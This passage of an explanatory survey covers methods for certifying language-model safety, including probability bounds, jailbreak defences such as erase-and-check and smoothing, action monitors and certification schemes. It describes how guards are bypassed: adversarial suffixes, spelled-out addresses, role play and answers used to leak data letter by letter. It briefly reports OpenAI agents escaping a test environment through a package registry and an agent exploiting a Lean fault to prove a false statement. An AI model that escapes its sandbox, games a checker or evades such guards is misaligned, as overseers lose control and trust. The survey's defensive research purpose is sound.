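| The same, complete | 0.05 | Judge finds a violation | 0.62 to 0.95 |

After four runs of the model, 0.62 of the probability is compliant, 0.05 is violating and 0.33 is unresolved. If every unresolved response turned out to be a violation, the probability of compliance would be 0.62. If they all complied, it would be 0.95. In general, if *C* is the set of responses found compliant, *V* the set found violating and μ the probability of a response, the true probability of compliance *P* satisfies

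$$\sum_{s \in C}\mu(s)\;\le\;P\;\le\;1-\sum_{s \in V}\mu(s)$$

These limits are certain for the given judge, not just 95% likely to hold, and each new verdict narrows them. Judging an unfinished response can sometimes save work. Once a response contains Jane's address, every continuation violates the rule, so the verifier could have counted the whole 0.06 branch as a violation without running the model again. The upper limit would then be 0.94.

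Wadhwa and colleagues prove that extending the most probable partial response first is optimal in one specific sense. Suppose the assessor wants to resolve every complete or partial response whose probability is above some tolerance. Any method of this kind has to extend every partial response above the tolerance, and BEAVER extends exactly those. This works because adding a token can never increase a response's probability.

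Long responses are difficult for the same reason. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 32 tokens has a probability of 0.034, well above a tolerance of 0.001, but a response of 300 tokens has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Most of the probability is then spread over an enormous number of responses, each with a negligible share, and BEAVER would leave nearly all of it unresolved.

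### What the verifier found

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five openly available models with between 4 billion and 70 billion weights on three tasks, with 300 prompts per task. One was the test with Enron email addresses, where responses could have up to 16 tokens. In another, the models had to continue computer code from just before a line known to be insecure, and a pattern-matching program judged the responses. In the third, they had to complete a sentence likely to attract toxic language, and a trained classifier judged the responses. The limit in these last two tasks was 32 tokens. All the prompts included system prompts written to encourage violations.

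The researchers certified a prompt as safe if the lower limit on compliance was at least 90%, and as risky if the upper limit was below 90%. The table gives the number of safe, risky and undecided prompts, in that order.

| Model | Email addresses | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 147 / 153 / 0 | 54 / 103 / 143 | 142 / 54 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 151 / 145 / 4 | 59 / 117 / 124 | 1 / 281 / 18 |
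| Qwen2.5-14B | 86 / 162 / 52 | 19 / 120 / 161 | 0 / 262 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 124 / 157 / 19 | 57 / 97 / 146 | 74 / 93 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 133 / 151 / 16 | 25 / 155 / 120 | 1 / 279 / 20 |

For three of the five models, BEAVER certified at most one of the 300 toxic-text prompts as safe. This mostly reflects the models, because BEAVER proved that over 260 of the prompts were risky for each of them. On code, it left between 40% and 54% of prompts undecided, which reflects the limits of the method.

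A "safe" prompt can still have a violation probability of up to 10%, and at that rate someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting a violation. The prompt that reveals Jane Doe's address once in 85 attempts would count as safe. The 90% threshold is adjustable, but stricter thresholds require much more computation. For Qwen3-4B on code, each tenfold reduction in the tolerance took about five times as many runs of the model, and the average gap between the two limits fell from 0.39 to 0.25 and then to 0.15. If that pattern continued, reducing the average gap to one in a million would take roughly 10²² runs per prompt. This is a crude extrapolation, and prompts with very predictable responses need far fewer runs.

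The decoding settings strongly affect the results. The main results are for temperature 1 with the full vocabulary. When the researchers verified Qwen3-4B on code at temperature 0.7 with unlikely tokens discarded, the number of undecided prompts fell from 144 to 9 and the number certified safe rose from 53 to 189. A company that uses such settings can verify the model under them directly, but the result no longer applies if the company changes them.

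For short responses, the method is fast enough to use on a long list of prompts. Running 32 prompts at once, Wadhwa and colleagues needed an average of 0.4 seconds per prompt for email addresses and 4.7 seconds for code, so the chatbot's list of 60,000 questions would take between 7 and 78 hours. The results would support a claim about every question on the list, with a stated threshold, as long as the verifier decided every one. However, the claim would cover only the first 16 or 32 tokens of each response, because BEAVER treats a response that reaches the length limit as complete. A chatbot could therefore pass even if it revealed the address after a long apology.

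Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a baseline they built, which samples complete responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. If a model refuses in the same words six times out of ten, most samples repeat a response that the baseline has already counted. On toxic text, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as the baseline, with less than a quarter of the model runs. On email addresses, the two methods reached almost the same verdicts, but sampling took 13 times as many runs.

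Models that write out their reasoning before answering are harder to verify because the reasoning is far too long for the tree. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 reasoning texts for each of 10 prompts and computed bounds only for the answer that followed each text. In two such models, 22% and 49% of the reasoning texts whose draft code passed the judge led to an answer certified as risky. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line. The bounds on each answer are certain, but any claim about the model's reasoning in general is statistical.

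### From single prompts to a distribution

An assessor can combine these results with random sampling to make a claim about a distribution of prompts. As in the Enron result, Wadhwa and colleagues computed a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of prompts certified risky. Undecided prompts count as not risky, so the lower limit also holds for the true share. With 95% confidence, at least 27% of the prompts in the code distribution are risky for each model, and at least 46% are risky for Llama-3.3-70B. On toxic text, the lower limits range from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B.

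The upper limit does not offer similar reassurance, because some of the undecided prompts may be risky too. An assessor who wants to certify safety has to count the prompts certified safe instead. For Qwen3-4B and email addresses, that is 147 out of 300, and the same calculation shows that at least 43% of the distribution is safe in the 90% sense. The result is certain for each sampled prompt and statistical for the rest.

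### A bound that can only show danger

Nazeri and colleagues also search a tree of responses, but they look for harmful ones. They collect examples of harmful and harmless responses and average the model's hidden states for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with harm. The search then favours fairly probable branches whose hidden states point in this direction.

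If the direction is misleading, the result still can't be false. Every harmful branch the search finds has a known probability, and the sum of these probabilities is always a lower bound on the total probability of harm. A poor search gives a lower bound too small to be useful.

In the Phi-4 experiment on the ingredients of an explosive, sampling had given only an upper limit of about 26%. The search proved that the probability at temperature 1 was at least 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. For a similar prompt and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the lower limit was about 4 × 10⁻⁷, or one response in 2.4 million. The judge in both cases was a list of three chemical names, so these are the probabilities that a response mentions one of them.

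Such a result disproves a claim that the model never gives a forbidden response, and it gives developers examples for further training. It cannot show that the model is safe. The upper limit for the Llama prompt still comes from sampling and is about 5%, more than 100,000 times the lower limit. The true probability could be anywhere in between.

Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with Nazeri and colleagues' method on 50 prompts per task and two models, giving both methods the same budget. On code, BEAVER certified 19 prompts as risky for one model and 18 for the other, while Nazeri and colleagues' method certified 12 and 13. On toxic text, BEAVER certified 8 and 47, while the other method certified 6 and 20. Wadhwa and colleagues tested their own implementation of Nazeri and colleagues' method, and the 10% threshold favours a search that starts with likely responses. Nazeri and colleagues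 designed their method for harm that is too rare to sample, so an assessor might reasonably use both.

### The debate on proof-based safety

Some researchers want to base AI safety in general on proof. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that this is the only path to controlling highly capable AI. They reasoned that a sufficiently intelligent system could find any flaw that testing had missed, but could not do what a theorem rules out. Because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, they added, people could let an untrusted AI write a program and its proof, and trust only a small proof checker. They hoped that AI tools could extract what a neural network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify than weights.

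David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a broader framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on a probability instead of being absolute.

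Much of the disagreement concerns the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objected that a proof applies to a mathematical description, and that nobody has a sufficiently accurate description of the physical systems behind the most serious threats. The objection hardly affects the chatbot's rule against email addresses, because compliance can be checked from the response alone. It matters more for a rule against helping a stalker find Jane Doe, because the world model would have to include what the stalker already knows and what else is available online.

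Supporters can reply that a world model does not need to be complete. It can allow for a range of possibilities where knowledge is lacking, and the operator can monitor the system and shut it down if events depart from the model. A guarantee with stated assumptions is also easier to criticise than a general assurance. These are good replies where the unknowns are limited, as in much of engineering. But a correct model of human behaviour might have to allow for so many possibilities that it would rule out nearly everything useful the system could do.

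Kang and Kim ask what risks remain once somebody has a proof of safety. They identify four conditions that the proof depends on but cannot establish. The checker must accept only valid proofs, the mathematical theory must be consistent, the definitions must capture what people mean by safety, and the model in the proof must match the deployed system.

Faults in the proof checker are a real concern. Kang and Kim report that developers recently fixed several faults in Lean, a widely used checker, that could have let it accept invalid proofs. An OpenAI agent had found two ways to use one of these faults to prove a false statement. A second, independent checker reduces this risk considerably. It is harder to ensure that the proof matches the deployed system, because attackers look for differences between the two. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment through a package registry,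 the one component with limited internet access. A proof that the environment's monitor blocked every forbidden action on the paths it watched would not have covered that path.

The supporters' case that the proofs can be found has become stronger. In October 2026, OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs written for Lean. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends on AI systems becoming good at this kind of work. But each of those proofs concerns a statement that mathematicians can write down precisely, and a trained network may have no short proof of safety. If any prompt produces a violation, a strict safety claim has no valid proof.

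Kang and Kim call proof the only route to assurance of safety because they define a statement as assured only if somebody has derived it in a formal system. An assessor who accepts 95% confidence can use other methods, but Kang and Kim's engineering advice doesn't depend on their definition. They recommend designing a system that includes an AI agent so that its safety is proved before deployment, instead of building it first and looking for a proof afterwards. Current training methods don't produce such proofs for a model's weights, so a developer following this advice has to start with the software around the model and restrict the model's inputs and outputs.

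## Designing a system so that a guarantee can hold

The most drastic way to restrict a chatbot's inputs is to replace the text box with a menu of questions. The assessor then knows every prompt in advance and can test them all. Milder restrictions leave users more freedom but give weaker guarantees.

### Fixed menus of questions or answers

Suppose the company offers 50 question templates, such as "How do I return my [product]?", and a list of 200 products. Users can then send 50 × 200 = 10,000 different prompts. Running and judging them all at one cent each costs $100, and a person who spends a minute on each response can read them all in about 167 hours. If none of the responses violates the policy, that result covers every prompt the chatbot accepts.

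This works only if the company's server rejects anything that isn't on the menu, because a user can bypass a restriction that exists only in the browser. The prompt must also contain nothing else that changes, such as a web page or a customer's record. Each question must start a new conversation, since two questions in a row would make 100 million combinations.

The output has to be deterministic too. Temperature 0 may not ensure this, so the safest method is to store the 10,000 reviewed responses and send those to users. If the company generates new responses at temperature 1, testing becomes far more expensive. To show with 95% confidence that every prompt has a violation probability below 1 in 1,000, the assessor must divide the 5% chance of error among the 10,000 prompts. Each prompt then needs about 12,200 responses with no violations, which brings the cost to $1.2 million.

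A company can also keep the text box and restrict the answers. If the model only chooses among 300 texts that people have approved, no prompt can produce anything else, and reviewers can read all 300 in a day. But an approved answer may be wrong for the question. For example, reviewers might approve "Yes, that is safe" with a toaster on a worktop in mind, and the model might give that answer to someone asking about a toaster in a bath. The choice of answer can also carry information. If the model has access to Jane Doe's address, an attacker might get it to use a different approved answer for each letter and read the address from the sequence. This attack is far-fetched, but a proof that the address can't leak would have to rule it out.

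The main drawback of a menu is that users can't ask about anything its designers didn't foresee. Amer and colleagues warn that blocking permitted content can be dangerous, because it may withhold information people need to recognise a problem. For example, a customer who finds Jane's address on the company's website can't report it if the menu has no entry for that.

### Controlling the form of a response

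Constrained decoding allows far more responses than a menu. Before choosing each token, the software assigns zero probability to every token that would break a formal rule, then rescales the remaining probabilities.

The software can ban a string using an automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states that reads text one character at a time. For "jane@", the state records how many characters of the banned string the text currently ends with, from zero to four. After "ja", an "n" moves the automaton from state two to state three, while an "x" returns it to state zero. The software runs each candidate token through the automaton and removes any that would complete the string. One automaton can handle all 3,000 customer addresses, with at most 60,000 states if each address has 20 characters. No prompt can then make the chatbot write a listed address in its usual form.

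Banning "jane@" doesn't block "jane at", and can make it more common. Suppose 2% of responses begin "Her address is", and the next token is then "jane@" 90% of the time, "jane at" 6% of the time and something harmless 4% of the time. Without the ban, the spelled-out address appears in 0.12% of responses. With "jane@" removed, "jane at" comes next 60% of the time, so the rate rises to 1.2%. If the software instead discarded any response containing "jane@" and generated another, the rate would stay at about 0.12%, because most new responses would begin with a refusal.

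A rule about form guarantees acceptable meaning only if every text of that form is acceptable. A company could meet this condition by allowing only a product name followed by one of five delivery statuses, which in effect limits the model to a fixed list of answers. A rule that requires valid sentences without an "@" sign allows almost any content.

### Erasing what an attacker added

A company that needs free text can still use a guard that comes with a theorem. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed what they describe as the first one for attacks on language models. Other researchers had recently shown that 20 apparently meaningless tokens at the end of a harmful request could make a model comply. The defence, called erase-and-check, puts a loop around an ordinary filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe:

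1. Run the filter on the prompt as received.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until *d* tokens are gone.
3. Block the prompt if the filter labelled any version as harmful.

Suppose the filter flags "What is Jane Doe's email address?" and an attacker adds 12 tokens at the end. After 12 deletions, the filter receives the original question and flags it, so the guard blocks the prompt whatever those tokens were. With *d* = 20 and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, 21 checks cover about 10¹⁰⁶ possible endings.

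Protecting against tokens added elsewhere takes more checks, because their positions are unknown. The table gives the number of checks for a prompt that has 100 tokens when it arrives.

| Additions covered | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 tokens, each anywhere | 166,751 |
| Up to 20 tokens, each anywhere | 7 × 10²⁰ |

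The third figure is the number of ways to delete zero, one, two or three tokens from 100, which is 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700. Kumar and colleagues tested this mode on harmless prompts that averaged about 14 tokens. Covering up to six added tokens took 28 seconds per prompt, even with a small, fast filter.

The guard detects an attack if the filter would have flagged the original request, so its certified detection rate is the filter's detection rate on unaltered requests. A filter based on Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests. A small classifier trained for the task flagged all 120 of its test requests, which gives 95% confidence that it would flag at least 97.5% of new requests from the same source. Without the loop, a 20-token attack got every harmful request past this classifier.

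The certificate doesn't cover requests that the filter misses in their original form or that the attacker paraphrases instead of extending. It also measures added text in tokens, but added characters can merge with the end of the request into a single token. For example, if someone adds "es" to a request ending in "address", the tokenizer may produce the single token "addresses". Deleting that token also removes "address", so the filter might never receive the original request, which it would have flagged. Deleting one character at a time would avoid this problem but require more checks.

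The guard is more likely to block harmless prompts, because its filter has more chances to make a mistake. When Kumar and colleagues allowed for 20 added tokens at the end, the guard correctly passed 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and 98% with the small classifier. ChatGPT wrote these prompts on subjects that are easy to recognise as harmless, such as solar energy and the life of Marie Curie. Even a perfectly accurate filter can cause a false alarm. A customer might complain, "What is Jane Doe's email address doing on your public website?" Deleting the end of that sentence leaves a request for her address, so the guard blocks the complaint.

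Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the shortened versions. This detected more than 90% of the attacks in their test, but it comes with no guarantee.

### Averaging over random changes

Randomised smoothing can provide a guarantee that holds when an attacker replaces words in a prompt. The guard makes many randomly altered copies of the prompt, runs a filter on each and takes the most common verdict. *CluCERT* (2025), for example, masks some words and replaces them with similar ones.

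A simple version hides random tokens in each copy of a prompt. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens, each copy keeps five, and the attacker has replaced two. The chance that a copy keeps neither replaced token is (15 × 14) / (20 × 19), or about 55%. These copies match copies of the original request, so the filter gives them the same labels. If it flags 95% of the original's copies, it must flag at least 50.3% of the altered prompt's copies, because only 44.7% can differ. That is a majority, so the certificate covers any two replacements. With three, only 40% of the copies are unaffected, and the proof no longer guarantees a majority.

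*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) derives the tightest limit that follows from the share of flagged copies alone. For a filter based on GPT-4o, they could certify an average of 2.02 changed tokens. For one based on Llama-3-8B, with changes allowed only in a region at the end of the prompt, the average was 6.41. Attackers can easily change more tokens than that. A filter's verdict also shouldn't stay the same however much the prompt changes. Chen and colleagues give the example of a harmful request followed by an instruction to refuse and explain the danger. The prompt as a whole is then arguably harmless.

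Smoothing certifies less than erase-and-check partly because it needs a majority of copies to be flagged, while erase-and-check needs only one. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over their shortened prompts could certify additions of at most half the maximum number of deletions.

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) hide tokens only in the part of the prompt an attacker can change, and train the model to cope with the gaps. They report that the success rate of one type of attack on Llama-3 fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, with 94.1% utility on harmless prompts. These figures are encouraging, but they cover only the tested attacks and don't measure the size of the certified region.

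Some certificates also depend on an assumption about the attack. SmoothLLM, an earlier method, changes random characters in the prompt and combines the resulting responses. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, since success rates decline gradually, and instead assumes that the attack fails with at least a stated probability. This probability must be estimated from known attacks. The estimate may not apply to a role play written in plain English, which would probably still work with a few typing errors. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a smoothing defence for closed models too. Assessors should check which attacks a guarantee covers.

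### Limiting a response for every prompt

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that limits the probability of any given response, however an attacker writes the prompt. The method uses a second, much smaller language model called a guide. Developers train the guide only on text from the permitted domain, such as customer service, and it never receives the user's prompt.

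For a prompt *x*, let *L*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the main model produces a response *y* of *N* tokens, and let *G*(*y*) be the guide's probability for the same text. The software generates a response and releases it only if

$$\log_2 \frac{L(y\mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN$$

where *k* is a threshold the operator chooses. Otherwise it tries again, up to *T* times in total, and then declines to answer.

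The guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. In one attempt, the system releases *y* with probability *L*(*y*|*x*) if *y* passes the test and with probability zero if it doesn't. If it passes, the test itself ensures that *L*(*y*|*x*) is at most 2^(*kN*) *G*(*y*). The same limit therefore holds in both cases, and *T* attempts can multiply the probability by at most *T*. Writing *M* for the whole system, we get

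$$M(y\mid x) \le T \cdot 2^{kN} \cdot G(y) \quad\text{for every prompt } x$$

The prompt doesn't appear on the right side, so no wording of it can raise the limit.

Suppose *k* is 5, *T* is 1, and a ten-token response reveals Jane Doe's address. The guide was trained on nothing like it and gives each token a probability of 1 in 1,000, or 10⁻³⁰ for the whole response. The limit on the system's probability of producing the response is 2⁵⁰ × 10⁻³⁰, about 10⁻¹⁵. If an attacker gets the main model to give each token a probability of 0.9, the ratio is 900 per token. Its base-2 logarithm, 9.8, exceeds 5, so the software rejects the response. If the main model gives each token a probability of only 0.02, the response passes, but the model produces it only about once in 10¹⁷ attempts. For an ordinary ten-token answer about deliveries, the guide might give each token a probability of 0.1. The limit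 is then far above 1, so it does not restrict the answer.

Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. The main models had 2 or 8 billion weights, and the guides had between 34 and 184 million. In all three domains, when *k* was set so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of in-domain responses, 95% of the off-topic test responses had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰.

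Stricter guarantees made the medical system less useful. The unrestricted model scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. The score fell to 66.7% with a required limit of 10⁻⁵ for every off-topic response in the test collection, and to 47.7% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰. An answer counted only if it was correct and the system would have released it.

Each of these limits applies to one exact text. "Her address is" followed by the address has one limit, and the same response with "Sure!" in front has another. To bound the probability of any forbidden response, the assessor has to add the limits for all of them. Emde and colleagues consider this intractable because the number of forbidden texts grows exponentially with length and nobody can describe the set precisely. They instead use the largest limit in a finite test collection.

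A limit that is reasonable for a single text can be too weak for a collection. For a service that handles ten requests a second, Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹ if the operator can tolerate one unwanted response a year. For a collection of 10,000 texts, the individual limits could add up to 10⁻⁵, which would allow about 3,000 unwanted responses a year. The true rate may be far lower, but the certificate doesn't prove that it is.

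The total probability of a forbidden response is hard to limit because the threshold grows with length. Adding the formula over all forbidden responses of *N* tokens gives *T* × 2^(*kN*) times the guide's total probability of producing any of them. With *k* = 5, the multiplier 2^(*kN*) is about 10¹⁵ for ten tokens and 10¹⁵⁰ for 100. A fixed threshold of 10 bits for the whole response would keep the multiplier at 1,024. If the guide went off topic less than once in 10 million responses, which an assessor could check by sampling, the whole system would go off topic less than about once in 10,000 responses for any prompt. However, because the main model receives the question, it gives a good answer a higher probability than the guide does. If it gives each token twice the probability, as in one of Emde and colleagues' illustrations, the answer reaches the 10-bit threshold in ten tokens.

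Because the guide evaluates the answer without seeing the prompt, it can also accept an answer that doesn't fit the question. Emde and colleagues describe a tax chatbot that may correctly answer "Once a year" to a question about tax reports, but could give the same answer to a question about how often to shower. A small guide also can't reliably distinguish a sentence from its opposite, so dangerous medical advice in ordinary medical language could pass. In the Jane Doe example, the company would have to remove customers' addresses from the guide's training text, or the guide might treat such addresses as a normal part of customer service.

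### Checking a response claim by claim

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) combines a guard that corrects responses as the model writes them with a statistical limit on the remaining risk. The software divides the response into claims, roughly sentences, at points where a full stop or line break is likely. At the end of each claim, the guard scores the text so far. If the score is too close to unsafe, the software deletes the latest claim and generates another. After too many failures, it adds random changes to the model's stored internal states to get a different continuation.

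Kang and colleagues state a theorem that, without those random changes, this procedure gives the same distribution as generating whole responses and keeping only those the guard accepts. They assume that a response is unacceptable if any earlier part of it was. A small example shows that the theorem can't be right as stated. Suppose the first sentence is equally likely to be "I can't share that" or "Here are her details", and the guard accepts both. It then rejects nine in ten continuations of "Here are her details" and no continuations of "I can't share that". Discarding whole rejected responses would leave "Here are her details" at the start of one response in 11, but rewriting only the latest sentence leaves it at the start of half of them. The ban on "jane@" produced the same distortion.

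The risk certificate doesn't depend on that theorem. The assessor runs the complete system on a calibration set of prompts and averages the guard's unsafety scores, which lie between 0 and 1. If the average is 0.02 over 1,000 prompts, the formula gives an upper limit of a little over 0.03 with 95% confidence. The proof limits the average risk over prompts like those in the calibration set, so the certificate is a distributional claim, and some prompts may be much riskier than the average. Kang and colleagues nevertheless write the result as though it limited the risk of each response.

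Kang and colleagues compared six methods on two collections of harmful requests with attack text added, and this method had the lowest risk. Every configuration they certified for a risk of 10% stayed below that level. The method took about seven seconds per response, or less than five when it reused earlier calculations. By comparison, generating ten responses and picking the safest took more than 40 seconds.

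The certificate covers risk as scored by a guard model. If the same guard also decides which claims to keep, it is in effect scoring its own choices, and the certificate looks better than it should. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the quality of the guard and that new kinds of attack can invalidate it. Their test attacks also targeted only the underlying model, not the model and guard together. An assessor should measure the risk with a separate judge and use attacks aimed at the whole system.

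### Checking actions instead of text

Software can often stop a forbidden action, such as deleting a file, without interpreting natural language. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) applies this idea to all the structured parts of the system around a language model. The model can propose an action in a fixed format but can't carry it out. A small program lets the action proceed only if it meets conditions that a proof checker has verified. One condition might be that the file to be deleted is in a temporary folder.

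Koomullil tested this in an isolated file system by injecting unsafe actions into the stream of proposals. The checked system blocked 67% of them, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns, and blocked no legitimate deletions. The target was 95%, so the system failed its strictest test. The proofs were sound, but the written conditions didn't cover the third of unsafe actions that got through. The log showed which conditions were missing, which is an advantage over a classifier that fails without an explanation.

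Koomullil's framework can also cover text, but the proofs then depend on models that interpret the text. In one test, the framework split answers into claims and compared them with source documents. It caught every contradiction that Koomullil had inserted but wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. The proof shows that the software correctly applies its blocking rule to the comparison results, but not that the comparison model interpreted the documents correctly.

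For Jane Doe, the most useful monitor would sit between the chatbot and the customer database. It would allow queries only for the logged-in customer's record, whatever query the model generates. If no other customer's address appears in the training data, the system prompt or any document the chatbot can read, the model never receives Jane's address during a conversation with a stranger, so its responses would be the same whatever her address was. Role play, foreign languages and shifted letters can't extract information the model doesn't have. This guarantee is much stronger than any offered by a filter on the response, and it requires no analysis of the weights.

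This requires the company to verify customers' identities and turn away some people with good reasons to ask. The company may also be unable to show that a model bought from another company was never trained on Jane's address. Even if it wasn't, the model could still generate the address from her name and the company's usual format. The monitor also has to control every other route to the data, such as backup files and employees' inboxes.

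Many other rules in a content policy address harm that comes from someone reading the response. A chatbot may insult a customer, give dangerous advice about mixing cleaning products or explain how to track down a stranger. The knowledge needed for such responses is often spread through the training data, so the company can't withhold it like a database record. It can only intercept the text before sending it, which requires a guard, with all the difficulties that involves.

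## What certification schemes require and what a certificate can say

Customers and regulators usually see only a certificate, not the assessor's test logs or proofs. What the certificate means depends on the scheme it was issued under. Some schemes cover how a product behaves, while others cover how it was built or how the organisation is run. The table shows what each of five schemes covers and whether it requires a universal claim.

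| Scheme | What it mainly examines | Does it demand a universal claim about behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, for aircraft software | The development process, including tests of the product | No, though a developer may prove one |
| IEC 61508, for industrial safety equipment | The development process, plus a failure rate for each safety function | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001, for managing AI | The organisation | No |
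| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | The system and its documentation, plus the provider's quality management | No |
| White House accord of September 2026 | The company's internal controls | No |

### Aircraft software and industrial equipment

DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011, is the main guidance for software on airliners. It sorts software into levels by how serious the effects of a failure could be. At Level A, where a failure could cause a crash, developers must meet 71 objectives, such as tracing each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Developers must meet 26 at Level D, where the effects would be minor.

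Level A, the strictest level, also requires tests to show that each condition in every decision in the code can change the outcome by itself. The three tests that covered every branch of the chatbot's guard would also meet this criterion. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but as few as 11 well-chosen tests can meet the criterion.

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, doesn't assign a failure rate to software that meets its objectives, because the rates that matter are far too low to measure by testing. Confidence in the software comes mostly from how it was developed, an approach that is hard to apply to a language model. The model's developer can document every training run but can't trace a rule about email addresses to particular weights.

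The DO-333 supplement lets developers replace some reviews and tests with proofs. The proof method must be sound, and developers must justify every assumption and still run some tests on the real hardware. These conditions would suit the ordinary software around a chatbot, such as a monitor that restricts database queries.

IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, such as emergency shutdowns in chemical plants, and sets numerical targets for four safety integrity levels. For equipment in continuous use, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and level 4 requires fewer than one in 100 million. For equipment that has to act no more than once a year, the levels instead limit the probability that it fails when needed, which must be less than 1 in 1,000 at level 3.

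A chatbot that violates its policy in 1 of 5,000 responses might seem to meet level 3. But at a million responses a month, or about 1,400 an hour, it violates the policy roughly every three and a half hours, about 27,000 times as often as level 1 allows for continuous use. A leaked address isn't a dangerous failure in the standard's sense, but the comparison shows why a certificate should state both the system's violation rate and how much people use it.

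The targets apply to a complete safety function, including hardware that wears out. For software, the standard recommends development techniques, and its recommendations become stricter at higher levels. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4.

### Quality management and the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, requires organisations to assign responsibilities for their AI work, assess its risks and choose controls. BSI (2026), a British standards body that also sells certification, describes the standard's requirements for design and testing as "process-level", with controls that the organisation can select. A certificate therefore shows that a company has a system for managing risks, but not how often its chatbot reveals someone's address.

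The EU AI Act regulates particular uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists sorting job applications and scoring people for loans among the high-risk uses. A customer-service chatbot would normally fall into a lower category, where the main duty is to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* says this duty became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The Act doesn't require anyone to certify that such a chatbot follows its owner's content policy.

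If the company used the same model to sort job applications, much heavier duties would apply. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. These dates are fixed, even if technical standards are late.

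The EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions. That wording fits a claim about performance over a distribution of inputs much better than a claim about every possible input. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself.

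Technical standards are supposed to make such general wording precise. The first, EN 18286, covers how an organisation sets up and maintains its quality management system, according to *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) by CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies that wrote the standard. Digital Policy Alert, a website that tracks regulation, reports that the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers who follow it are presumed to meet the Act's article on quality management.

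BSI points out that this article requires things ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't supply, including a procedure for reporting serious incidents. EN 18286 fills those gaps, but a developer with a good quality system can still produce a model with a high violation rate. The people who write the robustness standards will have to decide what "appropriate" means, so it matters who takes part. The European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, called for more openness about that work in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

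### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It has four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The controls focus on cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to computer systems in unintended ways. Much of an ordinary content policy, including the rule about Jane Doe's address, is outside these areas.

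The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the auditor's task as assessing "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This does not directly assess what users receive. The chatbot's guard operates as intended if it blocks every email address in ordinary form, so an auditor could truthfully confirm that it does while the chatbot still gives out "jane dot doe at example dot com".

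Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single way of testing, although the companies promise to meet regularly to agree on standards. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the White House announced some deadlines after a meeting on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Auditors could therefore start work a month before the standards they are meant to check against exist.

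### A scheme for applications built on language models

*A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme that examines behaviour. A certification authority decides what to check, an accredited laboratory runs the checks, and the authority signs the certificate. The checks cover the model's original training, its adaptation to a task, its responses to prompts, and the output it produces for other software.

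A language model may behave acceptably in several different ways, so the authority can't write down one expected result per test. The scheme instead works like this:

1. The authority draws a map of checks. Each check names a part of the application and a way of examining it, such as inspecting the training data or submitting a jailbreak.
2. The laboratory runs a check, and the result determines which one comes next. If a model configures a service to run as several copies, for example, the next check might be whether users' requests can reach them.
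3. The laboratory removes checks that failed or never ran, together with the routes that relied on them.
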